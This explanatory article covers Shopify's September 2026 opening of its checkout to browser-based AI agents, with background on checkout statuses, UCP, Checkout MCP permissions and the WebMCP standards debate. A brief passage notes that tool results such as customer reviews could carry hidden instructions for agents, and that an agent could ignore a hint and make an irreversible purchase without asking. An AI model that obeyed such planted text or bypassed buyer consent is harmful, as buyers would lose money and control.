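# Shopify's September 2026 opening of checkout to browser-based AI agents

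## What happened, and how checkouts and browser agents work

On 28 September 2026 Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for other businesses, opened its checkout to browser agents, which are AI systems that act for a person in a web browser, on the same pages the person would use. Shopify's earlier tools let an agent search a store, fill a cart and take the buyer to the checkout, according to its August notice to developers, *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. From 28 September an agent could also read the checkout, enter discount codes, change the address or delivery method, and place the order after the buyer had agreed to it. The merchants who run the stores did not have to do anything to enable this. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, quoted Shopify's statement that the tools do not "require merchant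 configuration", and added that the documentation describes no way to turn them off.

The change reached a large share of online retail at once because millions of businesses use Shopify's software. In the third quarter of 2026, they sold $119.1 billion worth of goods through it, net of refunds and including shipping, duties and value-added tax, according to Rijo's *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (2026). Shopify's own revenue for the quarter was $3.74 billion, or a little over $3 for every $100 that merchants sold. BNN Bloomberg's *Shopify reports US$462M Q3 net income* (2026) breaks that revenue into $836 million from subscriptions and $2.91 billion from "merchant solutions", which consists largely of payment fees and other charges that rise with sales. Shopify therefore earns most of its money when somebody completes an order, so it has a commercial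 interest in agents that can complete a checkout.

Shopify also told investors that orders arriving from AI searches had grown 3.3 times in a year. Rijo noted that the company called the starting base small and gave no number for it. The figure doesn't measure how many people let an agent place an order, because it counts all orders from buyers who came to a store through an AI search, whether the buyer or an agent filled in the checkout, and the quarter ended two days after the September release.

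### From storefront to payment

A buyer who wants hiking boots from a small shop that runs on Shopify starts on the storefront, the pages where the shop shows its goods. The merchant decides how these pages look and often adds pop-ups and special offers. The buyer picks a model, then a variant (brown, size 42), and puts it in the cart.

The cart is a list of items, quantities and prices. It doesn't commit the buyer or the shop to anything, so the buyer can leave it for a week or empty it. Its total is usually an estimate, because tax and shipping depend on an address the shop may not have yet.

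At checkout, the buyer gives an email address and a delivery address, chooses a delivery method and perhaps enters a discount code. The country determines which address fields appear, the address determines which delivery methods the shop can offer, and the delivery method changes the total. Some orders need more information. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* gives the example of a parcel to South Korea, which requires a personal customs code. Merchants can also install apps that add their own elements to the page, and some stores spread checkout over three pages while others use one.

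At the payment step, the buyer types in a card number or picks a card stored by a payment service such as Shopify's own Shop Pay. The buyer's bank may require a security check, such as a code sent to the buyer's phone. When the buyer presses the final button, the order goes through and a thank-you page shows the receipt. The buyer can leave without being charged at any point before that. Afterwards, money has moved and the shop owes the buyer the goods, so letting an agent complete a purchase is more serious than letting it fill a cart.

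The boot shop is the "merchant of record", the payments term for the business that counts as the seller in a transaction. It takes the buyer's payment, normally under its own name on the card statement, and is responsible for refunds, disputed charges and sales tax. A company that runs a shopping agent could in principle charge the buyer itself and then buy the boots from the shop, which would make it the seller from the buyer's point of view. Shopify rules this out for purchases through its agent systems, where it says the merchant "always remains the merchant of record". If an agent orders the wrong size, the return goes to the boot shop, as it would if the buyer had chosen the wrong size.

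Merchants shape much of their own storefronts, so two Shopify stores can look and behave quite differently. The checkout is much more uniform because Shopify supplies and runs it for every store. This let Shopify add agent tools to many stores' checkouts in one release, without waiting for each merchant to change anything.

### How a browser agent works a page

Without special tools, a browser agent has to check out through a page designed for people. The agent's AI model receives a description of the page and returns the next action. The description can take three forms, and many agents combine them.

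The simplest method is to give the model a screenshot. The model finds the "Continue" button, for example, and returns the position to click. This works on almost any page, but the model can misjudge a position or miss content further down the page that the screenshot doesn't show.

An agent can also read the page's "document object model" (DOM), the browser's live record of every element on the page. This gives it the exact text and fields, so it doesn't have to guess them from pixels. But a shop page can contain thousands of elements for layout or advertising, and the agent has to find the few other elements it needs.

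The accessibility tree is a shorter version of the same record. Browsers build it for screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities, and it lists each element's role, label and state, such as a text field labelled "Postal code" that is empty. This is close to ideal for an agent if the page's developers labelled its elements properly. If a button is just a picture of an arrow with no label, the tree lists it only as a button.

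Whichever form it uses, the agent works in a loop. It reads the page, the model chooses a click or a keystroke, the browser carries it out, and the agent reads the page again to see the result. At the boot shop's checkout, the agent enters the email address in one round and chooses the country in another, after which the address fields may have changed. When it types the street, a list of suggested addresses covers the fields below, and it has to pick one or close the list. It then waits for the delivery methods to load, chooses one, waits for the new total and checks it. Some agents fill several fields at once, but they still have to reread the page whenever it changes, which happens often during a checkout.

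Each round requires running the model, which takes time and money, and the agent can make a mistake in any round. Shopify calls this way of working "slow and error-prone" in *Web MCP tools*, a guide for developers. Shopify was promoting its own alternative, but the complaint follows from how the loop works. Merchants unintentionally make the task harder. McSaveney points to newsletter pop-ups, prize wheels and age checks, which are meant to interrupt human visitors. An agent either ignores them or gets stuck on them.

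A less obvious weakness of agents that click through a page is that the page doesn't indicate, in a fixed, machine-readable form, when the buyer has to approve a step in person. To such an agent, the button that opens the size chart and the button that places the order are the same kind of object. The wording on the second button is a strong hint, and a well-made agent will stop there and ask. In Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), an account by the company's engineering staff of how they built the tools, Yoav Weiss writes that many checkouts require explicit input or consent from the buyer before the sale can go through, and that an agent working by clicks has no "structured contract" that covers this.

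Agents could still buy things despite all this. In Shopify's own comparison, agents that operated the page in the ordinary way completed most of the checkouts they attempted. In September, Shopify added its own route through the checkout, with defined steps and a defined place for the buyer's approval. "Agents can now check out on Shopify" is a fair headline, but it leaves out that capable agents could already do so by operating the ordinary page.

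### Three ways for an agent to deal with a store

Shopify's engineers distinguish three ways an agent can shop, based on where it interacts with the merchant's system. Clicking through pages is one of them.

In the first, which they call server-side, the buyer talks to an assistant in an app, and the assistant's software exchanges messages with a server that handles the shop's products and orders. The agent never opens the store's pages. The exchanges rely on tools, which are named actions with defined inputs and outputs that software offers to an AI agent. For example, the agent can request "create a checkout with these items" and get back data in a known format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for how an agent finds out which tools a server offers and how it calls them.

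UCP (2026) specifies the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for carts, checkouts and orders that agents handle, and includes a sample call. The message names the tool, `create_checkout`, and supplies the contents of the checkout, a web address where the server can look up the agent's profile, and a long random code. If the connection drops just after an agent places an order, the agent cannot tell whether the order went through, so it sends the request again. The second request carries the same code, so the server can recognise it as a repeat and avoid placing the order twice. The specification requires the code for calls that complete or cancel a checkout.

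The reply also has a fixed form, which includes a status. On Shopify's servers, one possible status is `requires_escalation`, which comes with a link to the merchant's own checkout page, where the buyer takes over. With this status, the agent does not have to infer from a button's appearance that it should stop.

Shopify's main example of the server-side mode is Shop MCP, a server it runs for anyone who wants to build shopping into an agent. An agent can use it to search products across Shopify's merchants, build a cart, create a checkout for each merchant and look up past orders. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, if the buyer has signed in with Shop, Shopify's consumer service, the agent completes the checkout itself after the buyer confirms the total and chooses a payment method. Otherwise, the buyer reviews the order and pays on the merchant's page.

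The second mode is embedding, in which the agent's operator displays part of the merchant's store inside its own app. The buyer stays in the conversation with the assistant while the merchant's own checkout opens in a panel beside it. Shopify's standard for this is the Embedded Checkout Protocol.

In the third mode, which Shopify's engineers call "co-browsing", the agent works beside the buyer in a real browser session on the store's pages. One example is Google's "auto browse" feature in Gemini for Chrome, an agent that operates websites from within the browser. Shopify's term also covers browsers that run on a remote machine rather than the buyer's computer, and agents that do most of the work in the background until they need the buyer's attention. This is the mode that depended on the loop of looking and clicking, and the one the September release addressed. Through WebMCP, a proposed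 web standard, a page can now offer tools to an agent in the browser, much as a server does through MCP.

At checkout, the first and third modes differ in whose session the agent uses. An agent on a server creates its own checkout, refers to it by a number, and sends the buyer a link if the buyer has to act. A browser agent works on the checkout open in the buyer's tab. Its changes appear on that page, and the buyer can take any required action there.

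Shopify's advice about which mode to prefer depends on the audience. Its guide for developers, *Carts and checkout for agents*, recommends the server-side tools because an agent with its own session can work from anywhere, and reserves the browser tools for agents that already operate in the buyer's browser. Weiss, writing for Shopify's engineering blog, considers co-browsing "particularly important" because it lets merchants keep their visual identity and their direct relationship with buyers. Both positions are reasonable, since developers want the simplest route and merchants have more to lose from it. A buyer who orders through an assistant's chat window may never see the merchant's shop.

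## 2025 to spring 2026: the first rules and systems for agents that buy

In July 2025, Shopify published a notice that began "Checkouts are for humans" and prohibited automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Developers with a legitimate reason to connect to the checkout had to use Shopify's Checkout Kit, which displays the merchant's own checkout inside another app. The full wording appears in Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025).

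The sentence is ambiguous. If "without a final review step" applies only to the last item, Shopify was prohibiting every buy-for-me agent. If it also applies to the agents, an agent could fill in the checkout as long as the buyer reviewed the order before paying. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* took the milder view that Shopify disliked such purchases when no human was involved in the final step. The reference to Checkout Kit supports this view, since a buyer who pays through it sees the merchant's checkout first.

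### What a notice in robots.txt can do

Shopify put the notice in robots.txt, a plain text file that a website keeps at a fixed address for crawlers, the programs that search engines and AI companies use to collect pages. The file's rules list which parts of the site particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should stay out of. `Disallow: /search`, for example, means that crawlers should not open the site's search results. A crawler's operator can choose to ignore the rules, so a site that wants to keep a crawler out has to refuse its requests by other means. A browser agent may never request the file, because it opens pages as an ordinary browser does.

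Shopify wrote the notice as a comment, which software skips when it reads the file, so it had even less technical force than a rule. Ilya Grigorik, a senior Shopify engineer and technical adviser to its chief executive, wrote on X that the change "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents" and called it "a comment for curious humans". Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) reported that Shopify had no other reply when a reporter asked about the notice, which appeared on the stores of Alo Yoga, Allbirds and Brooklinen, among others.

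Grigorik was right about the file, but "is not permitted" still states a policy. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that the notice was aimed at developers "who will be poking around" and thinking of building automated checkout on top of Shopify merchants' stores. Some startups had already built such automation. Amazon was testing a "buy-for-me" feature, a phrase Shopify's notice also used, that bought goods from other companies' websites. Amazon later sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

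Shopify limits how many requests bots and agents can make to its stores, with the strictest limits on those that don't sign their requests, according to its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*. Web Bot Auth is a method of signing web requests so that a site can tell who operates the software making them. These limits slow anonymous agents down, but they don't ensure that a buyer has reviewed the order.

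### What became of the 2025 wording

It is uncertain whether the 2025 sentence still stood in late 2026. Shopify's default robots.txt still had a "Robots & Agent policy" heading at some point that year, but merchants could easily lose it when they customised the file. A merchant, luke-p, who had only wanted to change the hostname, noticed that the heading was missing from a customised copy, in the thread *How to keep custom robots.txt up to date*. Another merchant had the same problem, and added that the default file also contained lines about `agents.md`, a newer file of instructions for AI agents. Neither of them quoted the policy under the heading. Shero, however, writes in *Guide to llms.txt and agents.md for eCommerce in 2027* that Shopify doesn't mention its agent files in robots.txt at all.

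In May 2026, Shopify began serving a file of instructions for agents, `agents.md`, on every store, without emailing merchants about it. The file explains how an agent can search the store, build a cart and start a checkout. Standards Manual's *Agent Instructions*, one store's copy of the default text from that month, states that checkout requires human approval and that agents "must not complete payment without explicit buyer consent". When Shero checked Allbirds on 1 December 2026, its file still required the buyer's authorization before any order.

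Shopify now addresses the agents it named in 2025 in another part of the default text. In Girton College Shop's *Agent Instructions*, it recommends that browser-using agents and "buy-for-me" agents use the "Shop skill", a set of instructions they can install to buy through Shop. Shopify is therefore offering a way to buy to a type of agent it earlier told to stay away, or at least to stop before payment.

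The condition may have loosened too. A "final review step" comes at the end of a purchase, when the buyer can see the order. Consent can come earlier, so a buyer could in principle approve a purchase without looking at the finished order. Shop has terms for buyers who let a personal agent make purchases for them.

### Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

In 2025, Shopify objected to agents that had no arrangement with it. It was already working with Perplexity, and Modern Retail mentioned reports of a shopping pilot with OpenAI. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. It started with Etsy sellers in the United States, and Stripe promised that "over a million Shopify merchants" would follow, according to Blom's *The State of Shopify SEO in 2026*.

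OpenAI and Stripe also released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for connecting merchants' catalogues and checkouts to ChatGPT. The buyer would pick a product and pay for it in the conversation. The merchant would receive the order but lose the chance to show the buyer other products or offer a subscription.

OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout in March 2026, less than six months after launching it, as Shero recounts. People could still search for and compare products in ChatGPT, but they finished the purchase at the merchant's own checkout, on its site or in its app.

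One likely difficulty is that a chat window must reproduce whatever a merchant's checkout might require, or fail on some orders. Under Shopify's instructions for agents that complete purchases through its servers, even an agent with permission must be ready to send the buyer to the merchant's page, because the bank may require a security check or an app on the checkout may need an answer. A service that has built that route for difficult orders can use it for all orders.

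Merchants also had reason to be content with visitors sent from AI services. Blom cites Adobe Analytics figures showing that these visitors to US retail sites were 43% less likely to buy than other visitors in July 2024, but only 9% less likely in February 2025. On Cyber Monday 2025, while Instant Checkout was running, they were 17% more likely to buy, according to an Adobe figure that Shero gives. These figures don't measure purchases inside ChatGPT, so they can't show that Instant Checkout sold less. People who click through from an assistant may also have settled on a product before they arrive, which would raise the rate whatever the checkout was like. But the figures do suggest that a merchant could benefit from AI assistants and still keep its own checkout.

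On 24 March 2026, Shopify turned on Agentic Storefronts by default for eligible merchants. The feature lets them sell through AI services.

### UCP and the checkout object

By then Shopify had built a standard with Google, UCP, which Google announced on 11 January 2026. Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair were on its council before April 2026, when Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined, bringing it to ten companies. Stripe is therefore involved in both UCP and the protocol it built with OpenAI. UCP covers steps beyond payment, from finding a product to managing the order afterwards.

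An agent using UCP first opens a file at a fixed address on the store's website, `/.well-known/ucp`. The file lists the versions of the standard that the store supports, the address of the server that accepts the agent's calls, what the agent can do there and the accepted ways to pay. Versions are named by date, and the first is 2026-01-11. The agent publishes a similar profile, and the two sides use what both support.

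Once the buyer is ready to purchase, the agent and the store exchange a checkout object. This structured record of the purchase so far contains the items, the buyer's details, the delivery options, the total, the payment methods, a status and an expiry time. It also includes a `continue_url`, a link to the checkout on the merchant's site.

UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives an example in which Jane Doe of Springfield, Illinois, buys a pair of blue jeans. The agent sends the item's identifier, the quantity, the buyer's name and email address, and the delivery address, but no price. The store returns these details with a price of 5000, which means $50.00 because the amounts are in cents, plus $5.00 for standard shipping. It also lists express shipping at $10.00. When the agent selects express shipping and sends the details back, the store returns a new total of $60.00.

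The store calculates every amount, and the agent only chooses among the options it receives. This removes one source of error, because an agent clicking through a page may misread a total or miss a change to it. It also introduces new sources of error. For example, an update on Shopify replaces the entire checkout, so an agent that sends a new address without the items empties the order. The UCP documentation for Shopify's server warns developers about this.

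### The three statuses in one purchase

The status indicates what the agent can do next. Amadon started a discussion on Shopify's developer forum, *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, in which another developer, Manil Uppal, described a test purchase on a live store. The purchase went through the three main statuses in order.

Uppal's agent first created a checkout without a delivery address, and the store returned the status `incomplete`. This means that information is missing, and the checkout object normally includes messages that identify it. In one of Shopify's samples, the message shows that the shipping address has no postal code and gives the field where it belongs. The agent can then ask the buyer for the code and send an update, without searching a page for red error text.

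After Uppal's agent added the address, the status changed to `ready_for_complete`, meaning nothing was missing. The product cost $12.99, shipping was $5.99 and tax was $1.56, for a total of $20.54. The agent then called the tool that places the order and supplied a card token, a code that stands in for the card number.

The store returned the checkout with the status `requires_escalation` and no order. Its message said that the checkout was "ineligible for completion via API" and that the buyer should continue at the `continue_url`. Uppal's card was not charged. Shopify's *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP* mentions other reasons for this status, such as 3DS challenges, which are bank security checks, and cases where the buyer first has to opt in to the sales channel.

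Anyone who has the `continue_url` can open the buyer's checkout, so Shopify tells developers to share it only with that buyer and to keep it out of their logs.

### Who may complete a purchase through Checkout MCP

Uppal's agent had called Checkout MCP, the server-side tools through which Shopify offers UCP checkouts. The five tools create, read, update, complete and cancel a checkout. According to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an agent's access depends on how it identifies itself.

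| How the agent identifies itself | Build a cart | Create and update a checkout | Complete the purchase | Look up orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | Yes | No | No | No |
| By signing its requests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| With a token from Shopify | Yes | Yes | Only with Shopify's permission | With a further permission, and only orders placed through the agent |

Any developer can get a token from Shopify's developer dashboard, but permission to complete purchases is separate, and Amadon had asked how to get it. His company, Gratos, runs a gifting service in which the buyer reviews the products, recipient, shipping method and final total, then explicitly confirms the purchase. As described, the service would have met the 2025 demand for a final review step, but its agent got the same refusal as Uppal's.

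Alan_G, who answered for Shopify in Amadon's thread, eventually explained that two conditions apply. Shopify must have granted the permission to the agent's operator, and the merchant must have enabled that agent's sales channel on its store. Shopify decides the first case by case, with no public application or waiting list. Merchants can enable only agents that Shopify has accepted for this kind of checkout. He also warned developers not to read `ready_for_complete` as permission, because it means that the checkout has all its data, regardless of which agent makes the request.

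An agent can't easily find out in advance whether it can complete a purchase. CartAI, which sells checkout software for agents, reported in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform* that it had compared several merchants' UCP profiles and found that they declared the same capabilities and didn't indicate whether an agent could complete a purchase. Shopify's default `agents.md` made this more confusing. In May 2026, it described a typical purchase as ending with the agent calling `complete_checkout` after the buyer approved payment, although most agents didn't have permission to call it.

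For most developers, Checkout MCP could prepare a purchase by filling in nearly everything, but the buyer had to open the link and pay on the merchant's page. Shop MCP has its own rules. Several companies in the thread had already built the final step and were waiting for permission to use it. Shopify's forum listed further requests for access to delegated Shop Pay payments in October 2026.

Payment methods restricted access further. STAASH, a shopping app in India, found that two of the stores it worked with offered agents only Google Pay and Shopify's card system, while the stores themselves used the Indian payment companies Razorpay and Cashfree. Alan_G confirmed that neither company was available to agents through UCP. STAASH would have needed Shopify's permission even if they had been.

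Shopify also expects a buyer to be present. An agent with a token has to send the buyer's IP address with every tool call to a store, and Shopify states that a call from a scheduled job fails if there is no buyer. This is an obstacle for one developer in the thread, who wanted customers to authorize household groceries in advance and let the agent buy them. The requirement is a weak safeguard, though. Shopify says it rejects a missing or invalid address, but a valid one doesn't prove that the buyer is present or has seen the order.

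It makes sense to be careful about who can place orders, because a faulty agent with this permission could place them at many stores, and the merchants would have to deal with the returns. But Shopify hadn't published the criteria it used, so developers couldn't tell what they would have to change. The restriction also didn't keep their agents from buying. CartAI wrote in Amadon's thread that it was already completing Shopify orders with browser agents, that this was "working fine", and that it would move to UCP if Shopify let it.

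### What a browser agent still lacked

UCP did little for an agent already in the buyer's browser. Such an agent needed a way to work on the checkout open in the buyer's tab, perhaps with a cart the buyer had already filled and an email address they had entered.

If the agent used Checkout MCP instead, it would need a token or signed requests to create a new checkout. Without permission to complete that checkout, it would receive a `continue_url`. This link opens a checkout page for people, where the agent would have to go back to clicking.

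The checkout object Shopify had already built included the total, the delivery options and the reasons to stop. According to Shopify, its September 2026 browser tools use the same object. In spring 2026, the checkout page had no tools that let an agent read or change that object. The storefront tools Shopify introduced in August ended with `proceed_to_checkout`, which took the agent to the checkout, where it still had to click through the remaining steps.

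## WebMCP and Shopify's storefront tools of August 2026

Shopify built its August tools on WebMCP, a proposed standard for offering tools from a web page. Engineers at Microsoft and Google had been working on the proposal for about a year. WebMCP was still experimental when Shopify added it to merchants' storefronts, and agents could use it only in Chrome, Edge and other browsers built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code.

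### From Microsoft's proposal to Chrome's public trial

*Web Model Context API* (Nolan, Walderman and Lee, July 2025), published in Microsoft's collection of proposals for its Edge browser, proposed that web apps provide context and tools that other apps could use. Microsoft and Google then developed the idea together at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where browser makers and other companies work out standards for the web. Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, points out that WebMCP doesn't come from a single company, although Google's later publicity made it look like a Chrome project.

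W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group is developing WebMCP. By September 2025, the group's revised charter covered WebMCP. The charter, as quoted in minutes from W3C (2025), requires the group's designs to suit work in which "the user maintains visibility and remains in control". Shopify's tools fit this condition because they act in the tab the buyer is looking at. In January 2026, the group moved from an explanatory document to a draft specification (W3C, 2026).

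Google released a first version of WebMCP for developers on 10 February 2026 and announced it in Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026). To try it, developers had to install a test build of Chrome 146 and turn the feature on manually. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a call on 19 February, records a participant's report that the project's GitHub stars had risen from 500 to 1,400 in a few days. On the same call, the group welcomed Ates Goral and Ilya Grigorik of Shopify as new members. Grigorik was the engineer who had played down the company's 2025 notice about agents.

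In May, Google announced a public trial of WebMCP at its annual developer conference and said its own agent, Gemini in Chrome, would soon support the standard (Chrome for Developers, *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*, 2026). Sign-ups opened on 9 June (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

Google ran WebMCP as an origin trial, which lets a website use an unfinished browser feature with its ordinary visitors. The developer registers the site's origin, roughly its web address, with the browser maker and receives a token, a piece of coded text to include with the site's pages. When Chrome opens a page with a valid token, it turns the feature on for that page without the visitor having to change any settings. According to Chrome for Developers, a token works only on the domain the developer registered.

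Origin trials end on a set date so that sites don't come to depend on something the browser maker may still change or drop. In Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), Google's engineers proposed running this one from Chrome 149 to 156 and estimated that the feature would ship to everyone in Chrome 157. Mike Taylor, who approved the request, noted that this looked longer than usual, but it stayed within the six-month limit because Chrome would soon release a new version every two weeks. Microsoft ran a separate trial in Edge, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed its expiry date as 17 November 2026.

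### How a page offers a tool

A developer usually writes a tool in JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. The page's script then registers the tool with the browser. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, give the pattern in Google's documentation. A simplified tool for a shop's cart could look like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'add_to_cart',
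  description: 'Add one product variant to the cart. Returns the updated cart.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      variantId: { type: 'string', description: 'ID of the colour and size' },
      quantity: { type: 'integer', minimum: 1 }
    },
    required: ['variantId', 'quantity']
  },
  execute: async ({ variantId, quantity }) => {
    const cart = await shop.addToCart(variantId, quantity);
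    return JSON.stringify(cart);
  }
});
```

The name identifies the tool. The agent's AI model reads the description, which is in ordinary English, to decide whether the tool suits the buyer's request. The input schema defines the data the tool needs, which here is a variant's identifier, as text, and a whole number of at least 1. The last part, `execute`, is a function that in this example calls `shop.addToCart`, which stands for the code that already runs when a person presses the shop's "Add to cart" button. Chromium's engineers hoped that most tools would be thin wrappers around existing code, because otherwise a site would have to build and maintain the same function twice.

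The interface in the first line has been unsettled. In the February preview and Chromium's May notice, a page registered its tools through `navigator.modelContext`. The interface then moved to `document.modelContext`. In JavaScript, `navigator` represents the browser and `document` represents the page open in it. The new location makes sense because the tools belong to a page and disappear with it, but early adopters had to change their code.

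An agent first calls `getTools()`, which returns each tool's name, description, input schema and site of origin. The function stays in the page. The model chooses a tool and supplies the data, for example `{"variantId": "blue-m", "quantity": 1}`. The agent passes both to `executeTool()`, the browser runs the page's function, and the agent gets back the updated cart. An agent that works by clicking would need several rounds for the same step.

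This call was still changing while sites used it. According to Shopify's documentation from late November, the agent had to send its data as a text string in Chrome 153, and the call failed if it sent a JavaScript object. Google planned to accept objects from Chrome 155 and phase out strings.

The list of tools can also change during a visit, because a script can withdraw a tool that no longer applies and a new page brings its own tools. The browser signals these changes with a `toolchange` event, after which the agent should request the list again. If a tool takes the buyer to another page, `executeTool()` may return `null`, JavaScript's empty value, because the page that would have sent the result has closed. The agent has to treat this as a normal outcome and check which page it is on. If it took `null` for a failure, it might repeat an action that had already worked.

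Developers can attach hints to a tool. One marks a tool that only reads information. Another marks a tool with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. A third marks a tool whose results may include text from outsiders, such as customer reviews, which could contain hidden instructions for the agent. WebMCP can't make an agent respect these hints, so an agent could still book a flight without asking the user.

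Registering tools from a script is WebMCP's "imperative" method. In the "declarative" method, the developer adds a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form. InfoQ (2026) shows a flight search form that becomes a tool when given a `toolname` and a `tooldescription`. This takes much less work, but it suits only tasks that resemble filling in a form.

### How it differs from MCP on a server

WebMCP takes its name and its idea of a tool from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The draft specification, W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, compares a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. An MCP server communicates directly with an agent in the protocol's format, whereas a page using WebMCP gives its tools to the browser, which deals with the agent. WebMCP also leaves out parts of MCP that make sense only on a server, such as "resources", data that a server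 makes available for agents to read.

An agent can connect to an MCP server without opening the shop's website, but with WebMCP it has to open the page before it can find out whether the site has any tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists this among the proposal's limitations.

Shopify's stores have tools for both server agents and browser agents, according to *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* by nekuda, which makes a Chrome extension that shops with WebMCP tools. As with checkout, an agent on the server builds its own cart, while a browser agent changes the buyer's.

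Shopify's WebMCP tools don't accept the tokens that agents use on its checkout server. Instead, the page, the buyer's session and, later, the state of the checkout determine what the tools can do. A small developer could therefore use the same storefront tools as Google, even if Shopify would not allow its agent to complete purchases on the server.

### Apple's objection and an unfinished review

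The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026, two days after Google opened the trial. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (Osman, 2026) reports that the proposal's Google author then asked whether WebKit would accept WebMCP if it consisted only of the declarative method, and what changes would make the imperative method acceptable.

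WebKit objected that WebMCP addresses the wrong problem. Mike Wyrzykowski wrote for the team that if an agent struggles with a page, the page's HTML doesn't describe its contents well enough. He argued for improving HTML and ARIA, the labels that screen readers rely on, so that "the user, assistive technology, and agents all benefit". *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) endorses this view. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's further objection that an agent still has to interpret a tool's name and description, which are ordinary language, and that nothing guarantees the tool matches its description. WebDX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support, lists privacy, security and internationalization among WebKit's other concerns.

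Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who edits the specification, answered a similar argument in August. Farolino (2026) pointed out that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps through App Intents, a system in which developers declare an app's actions much as they would in WebMCP. Apple chose this even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. He also cited the first months of Chrome's trial, when sites registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times.

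The comparison with Siri is good. The registration count is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how many developers chose to register tools. A platform that registers ten tools on every page it serves, as Shopify did, can add millions of registrations with a single decision.

Yoav Weiss of Shopify made the case from a shop's point of view in a discussion preserved in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). He wrote that HTML might one day include a way to specify for the browser what an "add to cart" button does. But Shopify's tools also search a store's policies, browse its collections and show a particular variant of a product, and he expected the list to grow. He did not think it feasible to define HTML in advance for every such action on shops and every other kind of site. He was open to adding some common actions to HTML later, alongside WebMCP.

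Even with better labels, agents would still have to read the page, act and read it again, though WebKit is right that tools also require interpretation, since a model can pick the wrong one or misread its description. Idan Levin, whose company nekuda published its own benchmark, reported that agents working through the page's structure used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per task as agents with WebMCP, and took 4 to 5 times as long. These figures need independent support because nekuda sells into this market, but one would expect savings when one call replaces many steps.

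Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been more favourable than Apple. In June, one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position. By August, according to Farolino, Mozilla agreed that agents need something beyond better HTML and supported the imperative method in particular, with changes. This is Google's account, and Google wanted the negotiation to succeed. In October, Google was still changing the interface to win Mozilla's support, and Mozilla had not yet published its updated position.

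The most thorough outside review has come from W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which checks whether new features fit the rest of the web. Its members disagreed from the start. Christian Liebel liked the proposal, while Marcos Cáceres, who had also contributed to WebKit's position, thought it could seriously harm the web's architecture.

They also disagreed about security. At a meeting in August, Farolino argued that an agent can type private information into the wrong website whether or not the site uses WebMCP, so the safeguards belong in the agent and the browser. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG accepted the point, but replied that adding WebMCP to the web would endorse such agents, and that a new feature should improve on the present situation. Both arguments can hold, because WebMCP didn't create the danger but makes agents more useful, and so will probably lead more people to use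 them.

On 26 October, the TAG published its preliminary views. It acknowledged that agents working through ordinary pages can be slow and unreliable, and that WebMCP addresses this. Its main worry was a description of the page that only agents can see. If sites put functions there that people can't reach with a mouse, keyboard or screen reader, the result could be a "web for agents". Some members also wanted the declarative method finished first, because it builds on the forms that people already use. The TAG suggested renaming the proposal to something like "Tools", because "WebMCP" implies a connection with MCP that barely exists. It wanted these concerns addressed before WebMCP ships.

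WebMCP therefore remains a community group's draft and isn't on the formal track to become a W3C standard. W3C considered adding it to a working group's plans, which could put it on that track, and in September a W3C staff member was trying to set up a new group for communication between pages and agents. For Shopify, WebMCP's status means that Google could still change the interface its tools use, and that an agent in Safari can't use those tools.

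### Ten tools on every storefront

Shopify put the tools on its merchants' stores before announcing them. nekuda noticed a new script on the storefronts of Reebok, Steve Madden, Fenty Beauty, Alo Yoga and others. Alo Yoga was one of the stores that had carried the "Checkouts are for humans" notice a year earlier. Shopify announced the tools on 5 August 2026 with an effective date of 21 August, although the announcement described them as already live.

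The script registered ten tools, which Shopify's *WebMCP tools* divides into four groups.

| Group | Tool | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue | `search_catalog` | Searches products, collections, articles and pages |
| | `browse_store` | Lists collections, or the products in one of them |
| | `get_product` | Gets a product's variants, prices and stock |
| | `show_variant` | Opens a product page with a variant selected |
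| Cart | `get_cart` | Reads the items, quantities and totals |
| | `update_cart` | Adds or removes items, or changes quantities |
| | `cancel_cart` | Empties the cart |
| Checkout and orders | `proceed_to_checkout` | Takes the buyer to checkout |
| | `manage_orders` | Opens the buyer's order history |
| Store information | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | Answers questions about returns, shipping or opening hours |

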